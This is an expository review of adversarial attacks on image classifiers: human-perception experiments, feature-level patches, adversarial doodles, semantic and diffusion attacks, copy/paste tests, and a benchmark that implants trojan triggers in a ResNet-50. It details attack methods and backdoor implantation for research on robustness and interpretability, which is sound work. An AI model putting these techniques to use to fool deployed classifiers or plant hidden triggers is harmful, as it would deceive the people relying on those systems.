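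Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suspected that the limits of human eyesight were the reason, since some perturbations are too small for a monitor to display. That is a reasonable explanation for the panda, but not for the fooling images, because the same algorithm produced some that people could decipher and others that they couldn't.

Asking "What is this?" instead of "What did the machine say?" made almost no difference, which suggests that people were not using a special theory about machines. Still, as Zhou and Firestone point out, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. An experiment that tests whether a perturbation shifts people's judgement has to start from something they already recognise.

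### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 38 people in a laboratory. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

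The team built targeted perturbations against ten networks at once and gave each network a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could notice changes of this size, but with unlimited time they could generally still tell what the photograph showed.

Brief viewing makes people less accurate, so a small effect of the perturbation is easier to detect. It also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lack. It is uncertain how comparable this makes people and networks, because *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) reports that the differences arise before feedback has had much time to act.

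Any change to a photograph might make it harder to recognise. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the upright ones, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The difference was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

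The flipped control rules out a general loss of image quality as the explanation, but not the masking effect described earlier. In a two-way choice, a person who can't make out the cat has only "dog" left to choose, even if the perturbation contains nothing dog-like.

Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition with no correct answer. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40 steps, and offer only those two buttons. Merely fading the aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer either animal, yet all three groups chose the targeted one more often than chance. This is the study's best evidence that the perturbations add something people associate with the target. However, it only shows a preference between two wrong answers, which people could have without seeing either animal in the image.

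### Subtle changes with unlimited time

Perturbations of 32 steps can also hide parts of the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from hidden detail. They then tested smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, in three experiments with nearly 400 people each.

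Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because both versions showed the same object, its identity could not decide the answer. Each experiment paired the versions differently, to cover a weakness in the others:

- A cat made more cat-like for the networks, against the same cat made less so. The question is natural, but people might simply prefer the sharper picture.
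- A perturbation towards a wrong class, against its mirror image. The two have the same size and texture, but the intended one distorted the photograph more visibly. A separate test indicated that people were not choosing by distortion.
- One photograph pushed towards two different wrong classes, such as sheep and chair. The team asked for the more sheep-like version in some blocks and the more chair-like one in others. Someone choosing by sharpness or distortion would give the same answer to both questions, so this design rules out both explanations. Its drawback is that the question can sound absurd: which of these omelettes looks more like a cat?

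In all three designs, people chose the networks' answer more often than chance. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the difference was about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first design and 5 to 7 in the other two. Even a change of two brightness steps had a reliable, though very small, effect. At that size, people's choices in the sheep-or-chair design matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make it.

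The effect was spread fairly evenly over the images, so it did not come from a few unusual ones. Participants also made few errors when labeling single images with the largest perturbations, which suggests that the perturbations had not changed the true class.

This is good evidence that perturbations can shift people's judgement, but it reveals little about what people see. The images that swayed a separate network most were only slightly more likely to sway people, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. In another experiment, people preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks to those made with convolutional networks. Self-attention networks compare distant parts of an image directly. The preferred perturbations contained more edges, but the correlation between edge strength and people's choices was only 0.16.

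In the three main experiments, the team computed each perturbation against six networks and made it work under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Like averaging, this favours structure that many models share, so the result may not hold for an ordinary perturbation made against one network.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations affect people much more when they are made using an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and offered nine animal categories. In the main comparisons, they limited the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 20 brightness steps per value, though the attack can concentrate the change in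 a few places. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

With untargeted perturbations from a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. With targeted ones, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same size limit didn't make people more likely to choose the target, so the size of the change can't explain the result. Moving photographs towards a real picture of the target, up to the same limit, had no effect either. To correct the scores for inattention, the researchers mixed in plain circles and triangles and measured how often each person got those wrong.

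The untargeted effect changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste alone does not explain it. But if most people see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, the image arguably now shows a bird, and a model that answers "bird" has not been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues could answer this objection because people with unlimited time still saw the original object in their images. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited viewing, so some of their images may be successful edits rather than adversarial examples.

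Even so, following the gradient of a robust network leads to features that people use, whereas following the gradient of a single ordinary network mostly does not. Similarly, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people recognised images generated from a robust network significantly more often than images generated from a standard one. Veerabadran and colleagues did find small shifts with ordinary networks, but this doesn't contradict these results, because they combined several networks and used side-by-side comparison, which is more sensitive than a choice among nine categories.

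### Where people and robust networks part

A model can share some features with people and still divide categories differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) searched an image generator for pictures that pairs of robust classifiers labelled with confidence but differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

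The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make two of them disagree, so none did much better than the rest. The average had to be 50%, because each human answer matched exactly one classifier of the pair, but a classifier with human-like judgement could have scored over 85%. That is how often the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer. Seventeen robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

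These pictures were not small changes to photographs, and adversarial training only constrains a model's answers close to its training images. The result is therefore compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues, but it limits what we can conclude from theirs. The evidence from brain recordings is also mixed. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes using image perturbations to steer groups of visual neurons. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that nine robust networks were no more similar to macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks were, on a measure based on classification decisions.

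There is less evidence from human participants for vision-language models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked for signs of tampering and flagged 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 steps, and 27.4% at 8. This measures whether people notice a change, but someone may notice static and still see the same object, or be swayed by a change they never notice. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether attacks on these models shift what people think an image shows.

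In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) used a separate classifier in place of people. They altered photographs so that CLIP and similar models matched them to a chosen word, then measured how much this raised the classifier's evidence for that word. Attacks on robust versions of CLIP raised it more than attacks on the ordinary version. But even with 64 steps, no attack raised it as much on average as blending the photograph equally with a real picture of the target. Within ordinary CLIP, a bigger gain in the model's own score did not predict a bigger gain in the classifier's evidence.

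None of these experiments directly shows that people see the pattern that drives the machine.

### A procedure for a sound test

1. Decide which claim is at issue and word the question to fit. "What did the machine say?" tests guessing, while "What is this?" or "Which looks more like a cat?" tests people's own judgement.
2. Draw the images at random from all successful attacks, before anyone has looked for patterns in them, and report results for each image as well as the average.
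3. Include the unaltered photograph, a flipped perturbation, and the same photograph pushed towards a second target. Add a blend with a real picture of the target, to confirm that the task can detect the target when it is present.
4. When people name images, offer labels that share the image's visible features, and a "Cannot tell" button. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses such a button to separate recognition from lucky guesses. For very small shifts, compare two versions side by side instead.
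5. Set the rules for excluding careless participants in advance. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, excludes anyone who fails two of six attention checks.
6. Repeat the test with unlimited viewing, to check that the true class has survived.
7. Report average agreement beside the chance rate, the agreement between people, and the score of a network that played no part in the attack.
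8. To test whether people see what drives the model, ask them to mark the pattern they notice. Then remove only that part of the perturbation, remove an equally strong part elsewhere for comparison, and measure how the model's answer changes in each case.

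## Making attacks that a person can describe

Researchers can also restrict the attacker to changes that people have words for, such as a new object, a different colour or a layer of fog. If the change fools the model, people can at least say what the attacker did. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes an early case for this approach, arguing that when a change looks random, it is hard to learn why the model's answer changed or how to prevent the error. Its attack slightly alters the strokes of a handwritten digit instead of adding scattered specks.

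The ringlet butterfly inspired *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021). The butterfly's wings have spots that look like eyes and stun predators. The spots work on many observers and against many backgrounds, and anyone can describe them. The team wanted to make attacks with the same properties against image classifiers.

### Changing a generator instead of the pixels

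An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture by passing it through a stack of layers. Changing the numbers inside a middle layer tends to alter shapes, textures or whole objects in the picture. Casper and colleagues call an attack built this way a feature-level attack. They used BigGAN, a generator that draws ImageNet classes, and tried three ways of getting the result into an image:

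- For a patch attack, the generator draws a small square picture, which the attacker pastes onto a photograph. It covers a sixteenth of the image.
- For a region attack, the attacker starts with a generated scene and replaces a square block of numbers in one layer. The remaining layers blend the change into the scene. The block is limited to an eighth of the layer.
- For a generalised patch attack, the attacker compares a region attack with the original scene, smooths the difference and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The attacker then cuts out that shape, whatever its outline, and pastes it onto other photographs.

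All three attacks minimise the same loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the generator's internal numbers, not to the pixels. The function $A$ builds the attacked image from a source image $x$, a random transformation $t$ and, for patches, a random position $l$. The first term is small when the classifier $C$ gives the target label $y_{\text{targ}}$. The loss is averaged over many images, transformations and positions, so the attack has to work across a wide range of them. For patches, the transformations include blur, rotation and changes of colour and perspective, which imitate the conditions of a real photograph.

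With nothing but the first term, an attacker who wanted the label "fly" might simply end up with a picture of a fly. Nobody would learn much from that, and the classifier would arguably be right. The second term, $L_{\text{reg}}$, therefore includes what the team calls disguise:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\lambda_1\,TV(a)+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{fake}}(p)+\lambda_3\,H\big(C'(p)\big)-\lambda_4\,\ell_{\text{targ}}\big(C'(p)\big)$$

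$p$ is the patch, cut out of the attacked image $a$ and resized, and each λ sets the weight of one term. The total variation $TV$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The term $\ell_{\text{fake}}$ comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and penalises patches that look fake. $H$ is the entropy of the output of a second classifier, $C'$, and is low when $C'$ is confident about some class. $\ell_{\text{targ}}$ is large when $C'$ gives the target a low probability, and its minus sign means that a large value lowers the total. Together, the terms favour a realistic picture of some definite thing other than the target, but they don't specify what that thing is.

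The team used adversarially trained networks for $C'$ because they made the features easier to interpret. This fits the finding that people respond more to perturbations made with robust networks.

The disguises don't always work. One patch designed to be classified as "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and pattern resemble a pufferfish's. When the patch is small, the crane's finer details may fade and leave the pufferfish colours more prominent. Casper and colleagues concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less adversarial it arguably is. They judged the disguises by eye and with classifiers, and did not ask participants to name what they saw.

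### How well the patches work

The team tested seven versions of the method on a ResNet-50 to find out what each part contributes. For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not classify as the target when given the patch alone. They then inserted each patch into 100 images and measured the network's average confidence in the target.

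One version was an ordinary pixel patch, made without the generator or any of the disguise terms but with the smoothness penalty and the random transformations. It had the weakest effect on the network. It also had more fine-grained patterns and fewer coherent objects, even though the search had started from a generated picture.

This result is surprising because any patch the generator can draw could also be made by changing pixels directly, so a perfect pixel search would do at least as well. The generator probably made good patches easier to find. The selection rule may also have hurt the pixel version, because it discarded every patch that the network recognised as the target, and those may have been the strongest.

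As a control, Casper and colleagues pasted in real photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. The average confidence in the target was only 0.0024, and it was 0.0018 for patches cropped from the centre of such photographs. Adding a small picture of a fly to a photograph of a bee therefore does little to make a model classify it as a fly. This means that an effective patch contains something that a real picture of the target lacks, which a description such as "a crane" may leave out.

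To test the patches physically, the team made 100 more with every disguise term and printed the ten with the highest average confidence. They photographed each one next to each of nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses, all of which the network classified correctly without a patch. The mean confidence in the target over the 90 photographs was 0.312, down by less than half from the digital version.

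The standard deviation was 0.318, as large as the mean, so the effect varied greatly between photographs. Both figures cover only the best tenth of the patches, and the 90 photographs are not independent, because they share ten patches and nine objects. The result is still good evidence that the patches don't depend on exact pixel values, since printing and photographing would have changed all of those values.

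The patches transferred less reliably. The team trained 64 of them against seven networks at once, then tested them on a ResNet-50 not used in the training. Many failed, though a sizable fraction reached an average confidence above 0.1.

Some of the features they found are sensible. Patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole. Patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, an association that a developer would want to know about and remove. Patches that made the model label bees as flies contained coloured balls, which gave the team the idea of checking this description by pasting a traffic light into pictures of bees.

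### Adversarial doodles

A generator can draw almost anything, so two people might describe the same patch differently. *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) limits the attacker to one or three thin black lines. Each line is a smooth Bézier curve whose shape depends on four control points.

The attack is untargeted and needs the classifier's gradients. A program draws the curves on the photograph so that gradients can pass from the pixels back to the control points, then moves the points to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. It also applies small random distortions to the doodle at every step, because a person copying it by hand won't place the lines exactly. Once a doodle has fooled the classifier under ten random distortions in a row, the program adds a penalty for the area it covers, to make it smaller. The attack often failed when this penalty was applied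 from the start. One doodle takes about half an hour on a graphics processor.

The experiment used 400 correctly classified photographs for each of two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained to recognise 101 classes. Twenty people then copied the successful doodles freehand in image-editing programs.

| Classifier and doodle | Photographs fooled by the computer's doodle | Photographs fooled by the hand copy | Share of copies that worked |
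|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one curve | 64 of 400 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50, three curves | 247 of 400 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT, one curve | 53 of 400 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT, three curves | 171 of 400 | 131 | 77% |

The hand copies matter more than the raw success rates because people can copy only what they can see. When a copy works, the visible lines are enough to cause the error. Far fewer copies worked when Nara and Matsui left the random distortions out of the search.

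They then looked through the successful doodles for the ResNet-50 and wrote down rules that they could try on new photographs:

- Three small circles on a helicopter make it an airplane.
- One curve on a leopard's body makes it a mayfly.
- One line on a wrench makes it an umbrella.

They drew new doodles by following each rule and show several that worked, but they don't report how often the rules failed or how often a random scribble would have worked. A rule may also hold for only one network, since at most 27% of the hand-copied doodles made for one classifier also fooled the other.

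Even a simple rule may not explain the error. One doodle made the ResNet-50 label a crab as an ant. A map of the areas that most influenced the model's answer showed that the lines had covered the part of the crab it normally relied on, leaving a leg that looked like an ant's. The lines look nothing like an ant, so the effect resembles the masking found in averaged perturbations. Nara and Matsui also acknowledge that some doodles destroy the picture's meaning.

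### Colour, texture and weather

People can also describe an attack that changes a property of the whole scene. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020) built one attack that changes colour and another that changes texture. For the colour attack, they removed a photograph's colours and had a colourisation network add new ones, guided by a few coloured hints. They adjusted the hints until the classifier gave the target label. For the texture attack, they found a photograph of the target class that the classifier already treated as similar to the original, then transferred some of its texture to the original.

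Both attacks made three ordinary networks predict the chosen label at least 98% of the time. When made for a ResNet-50, they fooled the other two networks 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for three earlier attacks.

The most informative pictures came from a cruder version of the attack, in which the team altered the colourisation network itself and let it produce unrealistic colours. The altered network turned a grey road blue to make the classifier classify a car as a tench, a kind of fish. An engineer could infer that the classifier associates blue surroundings with fish. The new colours were often common in photographs of the target class, such as green for golf carts.

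Bhattad and colleagues reported that people found their images more natural than those of other attacks. The *SCOOTER* study, in which 346 people rated images from six attacks, was less favourable. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), images from the colour attack averaged −1.67, compared with 0.92 for untouched photographs. The model under attack was adversarially trained, which may have forced the attack to make cruder changes. All six attacks, including three that used modern image generators, failed the study's test of being practically indistinguishable from real photographs. One of these three produced pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. A person can still describe an attack when its changes are visible, but when a picture has changed that much, someone needs to check that its true class is still the same.

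Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. According to *VENOM* (2025), attacks built on GANs, an older type of generator that includes BigGAN, had poor image quality and low success rates on large datasets. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) adds that early attacks could usually vary only one property, such as shape, texture or colour, whereas a diffusion model can vary many at once.

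Attacks are easiest to describe when they are written in words from the start. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) searched for prompts that made Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produce animal images that a classifier got wrong. Each prompt had slots for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and posture, and the background, weather and viewing angle. The search began with 20 random prompts per animal, kept and recombined those whose images the classifier most often got wrong, and used CLIP to keep the animal recognisable. A ResNet-101 misclassified 85.7% of the final images, compared with 29.3% of images made from random words and 1.0% of those made from a plain request for the animal.

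Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" were common in the successful prompts. The team put the frequent words into 12 new prompts, and the classifier got 72.9% of the resulting images wrong. They then searched Google for real photographs that fitted such descriptions. The classifier misclassified 21 of 50, compared with 7 of 50 for random descriptions. The samples are small and the prompts combined several words, so it is hard to say how many errors fog alone causes. Still, because the real photographs contain no perturbation, the result is good evidence that the described conditions cause errors. It also means that these errors are ordinary mistakes on unusual pictures rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense.

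A text description can also keep an attack realistic. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies attacks on models that draw road maps for automated driving. Without guidance, such an attack may warp the sky or nearby buildings, which no attacker could do on a real street. The researchers therefore used CLIP to steer the changes towards a written description of a condition that someone could reproduce. The guidance did not weaken the attack, and in some set-ups strengthened it by concentrating the changes on the road surface.

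Other diffusion attacks are harder to describe. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator on a few photographs of one subject, such as a long-eared corgi, and produced new pictures of it that the classifier got wrong. A person can see that it is the same dog, but because the pose, viewpoint and background all vary, they can't tell which of the many differences fooled the classifier.

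### What the restriction costs

All these methods fix in advance what kind of change the attacker can make. A crane appears in a patch because BigGAN generates ImageNet objects and the disguise terms favour a recognisable one. The recognisable crane therefore isn't evidence that a PGD perturbation contains anything people can name. When Casper and colleagues removed the generator and the disguise terms but attacked the same network, the patches lost much of their recognisable content. Feature-level attacks can show that a model has a particular false association, but not that ordinary attacks exploit it.

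An attack made with a generator can also contain changes that nobody would notice. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that if an attacker guides a diffusion model with only an ordinary classifier's gradient, the picture differs only by a small conventional perturbation from the one the model would have drawn anyway. To get visible features of the target class, they averaged the gradient over transformed copies of the picture and steered the generator with a prompt that named both the true class and the target class, such as "banana and burger".

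Pictures made this way to fool a ResNet-50 caused errors in eight other classifiers 37% to 60% of the time, compared with 4% to 12% for PGD. The added features may not explain all of this gap. Plain gradient guidance, which makes barely visible changes, still caused errors 26% to 35% of the time, perhaps because generated pictures are harder to classify than photographs. Some of the counted errors may also be partly correct, such as answering "banana" for a picture that contains both a burger and part of a banana.

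Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, tested more directly whether the part of an attack that people can name is what makes it succeed. They added a second object, the carrier, to the background of a picture and then used a diffusion model to push the whole picture towards a target label. In 5,398 of 5,400 attacked pictures, at least two of the three people who judged the picture still chose the original subject as its main content.

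For one version of the attack, the team painted white over the carrier in 1,130 pictures that the classifier had labelled as the target. The target label disappeared in 597 of them, or 53%. In the other 47%, the attack still worked without the object that a person would have pointed to. The 53% may overstate the carrier's role, because the white paint also changes the picture. The carrier was also usually not enough by itself. Even when the target was not among the classifier's top five answers before the attack, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did overall, so much of the effect must come from changes made during the attack.

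The choice of carrier also involves a trade-off. Other classifiers ranked the target class among their top five answers for 7.2% of the pictures when the carrier was a different kind of object that only looked somewhat like the target, and for 34.2% when it was an actual example of the target class. In the second case, though, the classifiers were partly right, because the pictures did contain the target.

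Freehand doodles and photographs from a web search are better evidence for a description, because no one has optimised their fine detail to fool the model.

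## Testing whether the described pattern is what fools the model

The patches that turned "bee" into "fly" contained coloured balls, but the classifier may have responded to something else, such as fine detail in their texture. Casper and colleagues call such unnoticed details "hidden motifs". To rule out hidden motifs, they require the description to predict a new failure. If coloured balls push the classifier from "bee" to "fly", a photograph of some other object with coloured balls should have the same effect, even though no one has adjusted its pixels.

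### The copy/paste test

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another to cause a misclassification that the tester has predicted. The tester chooses a source class and a target class, generates patches that make the classifier more likely to label source images as the target, and looks for any that resemble a real object. The tester then pastes photographs of that object into source images and checks whether the classifier gives the target label.

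In the team's main example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a bee with 55% confidence. After the team pasted in a traffic light, the model classified the photograph as a fly with 97% confidence.

However, the published pictures are a favourable selection. The team allowed up to ten natural objects per attack. Out of 50 source images, they showed the six in which confidence in the target rose the most, and reported the average confidence for those six only.

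Selection like this can produce impressive pictures by itself. Suppose that pasting any object at all into a picture of a bee makes the classifier answer "fly" 5% of the time. The probability that one object succeeds on at least six of 50 images is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{50-k}\approx0.038$$

With ten objects to choose from, the probability that at least one with no special effect produces enough successes to fill a row of six is $1-(1-0.038)^{10}\approx0.32$, or about one in three. The 5% is an assumption, and the real rate could be much lower. But the example shows why a success rate over all 50 images would be more informative than the best six. The bee in the main example was also an easy case, since the classifier was initially only 55% sure of it. Casper and colleagues describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

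The correct description also seems to depend on the source image. The team generated pictures that activated the network's "fly" output as strongly as possible, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Coloured balls therefore seem to push the network towards "fly" when the picture already contains a bee, but not in general. Similarly, pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant could change the answer to "African elephant", but the pictures generated for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian ones.

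### Baseballs, sharks and noodles

This way of testing a description is older. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, began with the network's internal activity rather than with an attack. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activity at one random position in each. They grouped similar activity patterns and generated a picture to represent each group's average. To compare two classes, they arranged these pictures by how strongly each group favoured one class over the other.

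In the comparison of grey whales and great white sharks, one picture on the shark side resembled a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. When the team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it classified it as "baseball".

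The team tested ten such patches for each pair of classes, on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the model's answer to the target class in about two out of five images, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with random noise, to check that the patches weren't just covering up evidence for the original class. This is stronger evidence than the six bees, because it includes a control and a success rate over many images. But the team tested only one network and warns that many comparisons between classes don't reveal a usable patch.

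Their third example probably has a different cause. Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan pushed the answer towards "wok", though less effectively. They suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Adding photographs of noodles in frying pans could correct that. The baseball error is harder to trace to the data, because few photographs of sharks contain baseballs. The network seems instead to have merged two things that look alike.

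### Automating the search

People had to find all these examples by looking at pictures and guessing. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the process in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), has four steps:

1. Make ten synthetic feature-level patches that push the source class towards the target class.
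2. Pass these patches and about 265,000 natural images through the classifier, and record the activity in its next-to-last layer.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of any synthetic patch. Leave out any image for which the classifier ranks the target among its top ten classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target the most.

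Before comparing the activity in step 3, SNAFUE multiplies each unit $j$ of the synthetic patches' activity by a weight:

$$w_j=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that unit's activity over the ten patches. A unit that is equally active for all ten keeps its full weight, while a unit that is active for only one drops out. Like averaging perturbations, this weighting is meant to keep what the attacks have in common. A second weight gives more influence to the synthetic patches that fool the classifier best.

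The team first tried SNAFUE on all nine copy/paste attacks they knew of against ImageNet classifiers, including those on bees and grey whales. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for every attack, and most resembled the objects people had already found.

They then ran a broader search on a ResNet-18, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most easily confused it with. This gave 5,000 attacks and 50,000 natural patches. They measured success as the share of source images that the network gave the target label with the patch, minus the share it gave that label without the patch. Of the natural patches, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time. The best patch reached that rate in 963 of the 5,000 attacks. The team also screened patches cut from real photographs of the target class in the same way, and 10.4% of those succeeded at least half the time.

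Many of the results are easy to describe. Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. The team attributes both errors to biases in the training data. Other errors seem to come from the network merging features, such as those of black-and-white birds and killer whales, or of red and orange cars and fiddler crabs.

These success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the team appears to have measured them on the same 50 images per class that it used to choose the patches. Screening hundreds of thousands of images is also a kind of optimisation, so a cat photograph might reach the final ten because of its lighting or background rather than the cat. That is less likely when the final set contains ten different cat photographs, but a stricter test would be to predict in advance that photographs of cats fool the model,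 then collect new ones and paste them into new images of envelopes.

SNAFUE did much worse when the classes were unrelated. The team tried to make the network classify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Perhaps the image collection lacked the right objects, or the search failed to find them. Much of a synthetic patch's effect may also come from detail that no ordinary object has, which is the worry about hidden motifs.

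### Finding misleading words inside CLIP

Researchers can also derive a description from the model's internals, without first making an attack. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) did this for CLIP in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. CLIP represents images and captions as directions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the class name whose direction is closest to the image's.

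The team traced how each neuron in the image model affects the output through the attention layers that come after it. They found that a neuron $n$ pushes the output mostly along one direction, $r_n$. Because words have directions in the same space, they could approximate $r_n$ as a sum of a few word directions:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_{j,n}\,t_j$$

where $t_j$ is the direction of word $j$ and $\gamma_{j,n}$ is its weight. Many neurons turned out to combine unrelated things. The words for one neuron included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car, so a picture of one might add evidence for the other.

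To find words that could mislead CLIP, take $v$ as the direction from the true class name to the wrong one. The team selected the 100 neurons most closely aligned with this direction and gave each word a score:

$$w_j=\sum_{n}\gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v,r_n\rangle$$

A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that push strongly towards the wrong class. The team gave the top 25 words to a language model, which wrote scene descriptions that combined some of them with the true class and left out the wrong class. An image generator then drew the scenes, and the team removed by hand any picture that contained the wrong class or lacked the true class.

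CLIP had to choose between the two classes. The table gives the number of pictures per 100 that fooled it, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the team used words from random neurons, words whose directions were closest to $v$, and words based on how the output changed when they replaced a neuron's activity with its average.

| True class and wrong answer | Words from the traced neurons | Words from replacing activity | Closest words | Words from random neurons |
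|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, classified as deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird, classified as frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship, classified as automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship, classified as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse, classified as automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, but the comparison with the other word lists matters more than the success rate. Nobody adjusted these pictures to fool the model, so the extra errors are good evidence that the words identify something that misleads it. The result is clear for dogs but not for birds, because the bird results varied too much across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 for the traced neurons and 2.9 for the closest words. Each scene also contained several of the words, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused an error.

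### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows all of a network's flaws, so these tests can't measure how many a method has missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by implanting flaws called trojans, which make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular trigger.

The team implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a few altered examples. They pasted a trigger patch into 1 in every 3,000 images, redrew another 1 in 3,000 using a trigger style, and relabelled about 1 in 1,500, all of which already contained a trigger object. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

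| Kind of trigger (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style of the whole image | Wood grain makes a ladle a "capuchin" | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural object in the scene | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

They then used nine methods to generate pictures of what would make the network give each wrong answer. The methods included ordinary adversarial patches, feature-level patches, SNAFUE and several ways of visualising what activates a neuron. A separate group of 100 people looked at the pictures from each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants. For each trojan, participants looked at ten pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%.

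The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time on average. Feature-level patches, a new version of them, SNAFUE and one of the visualisation methods did best. People did slightly better when they saw the pictures from all nine methods than when they saw those from any one method, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

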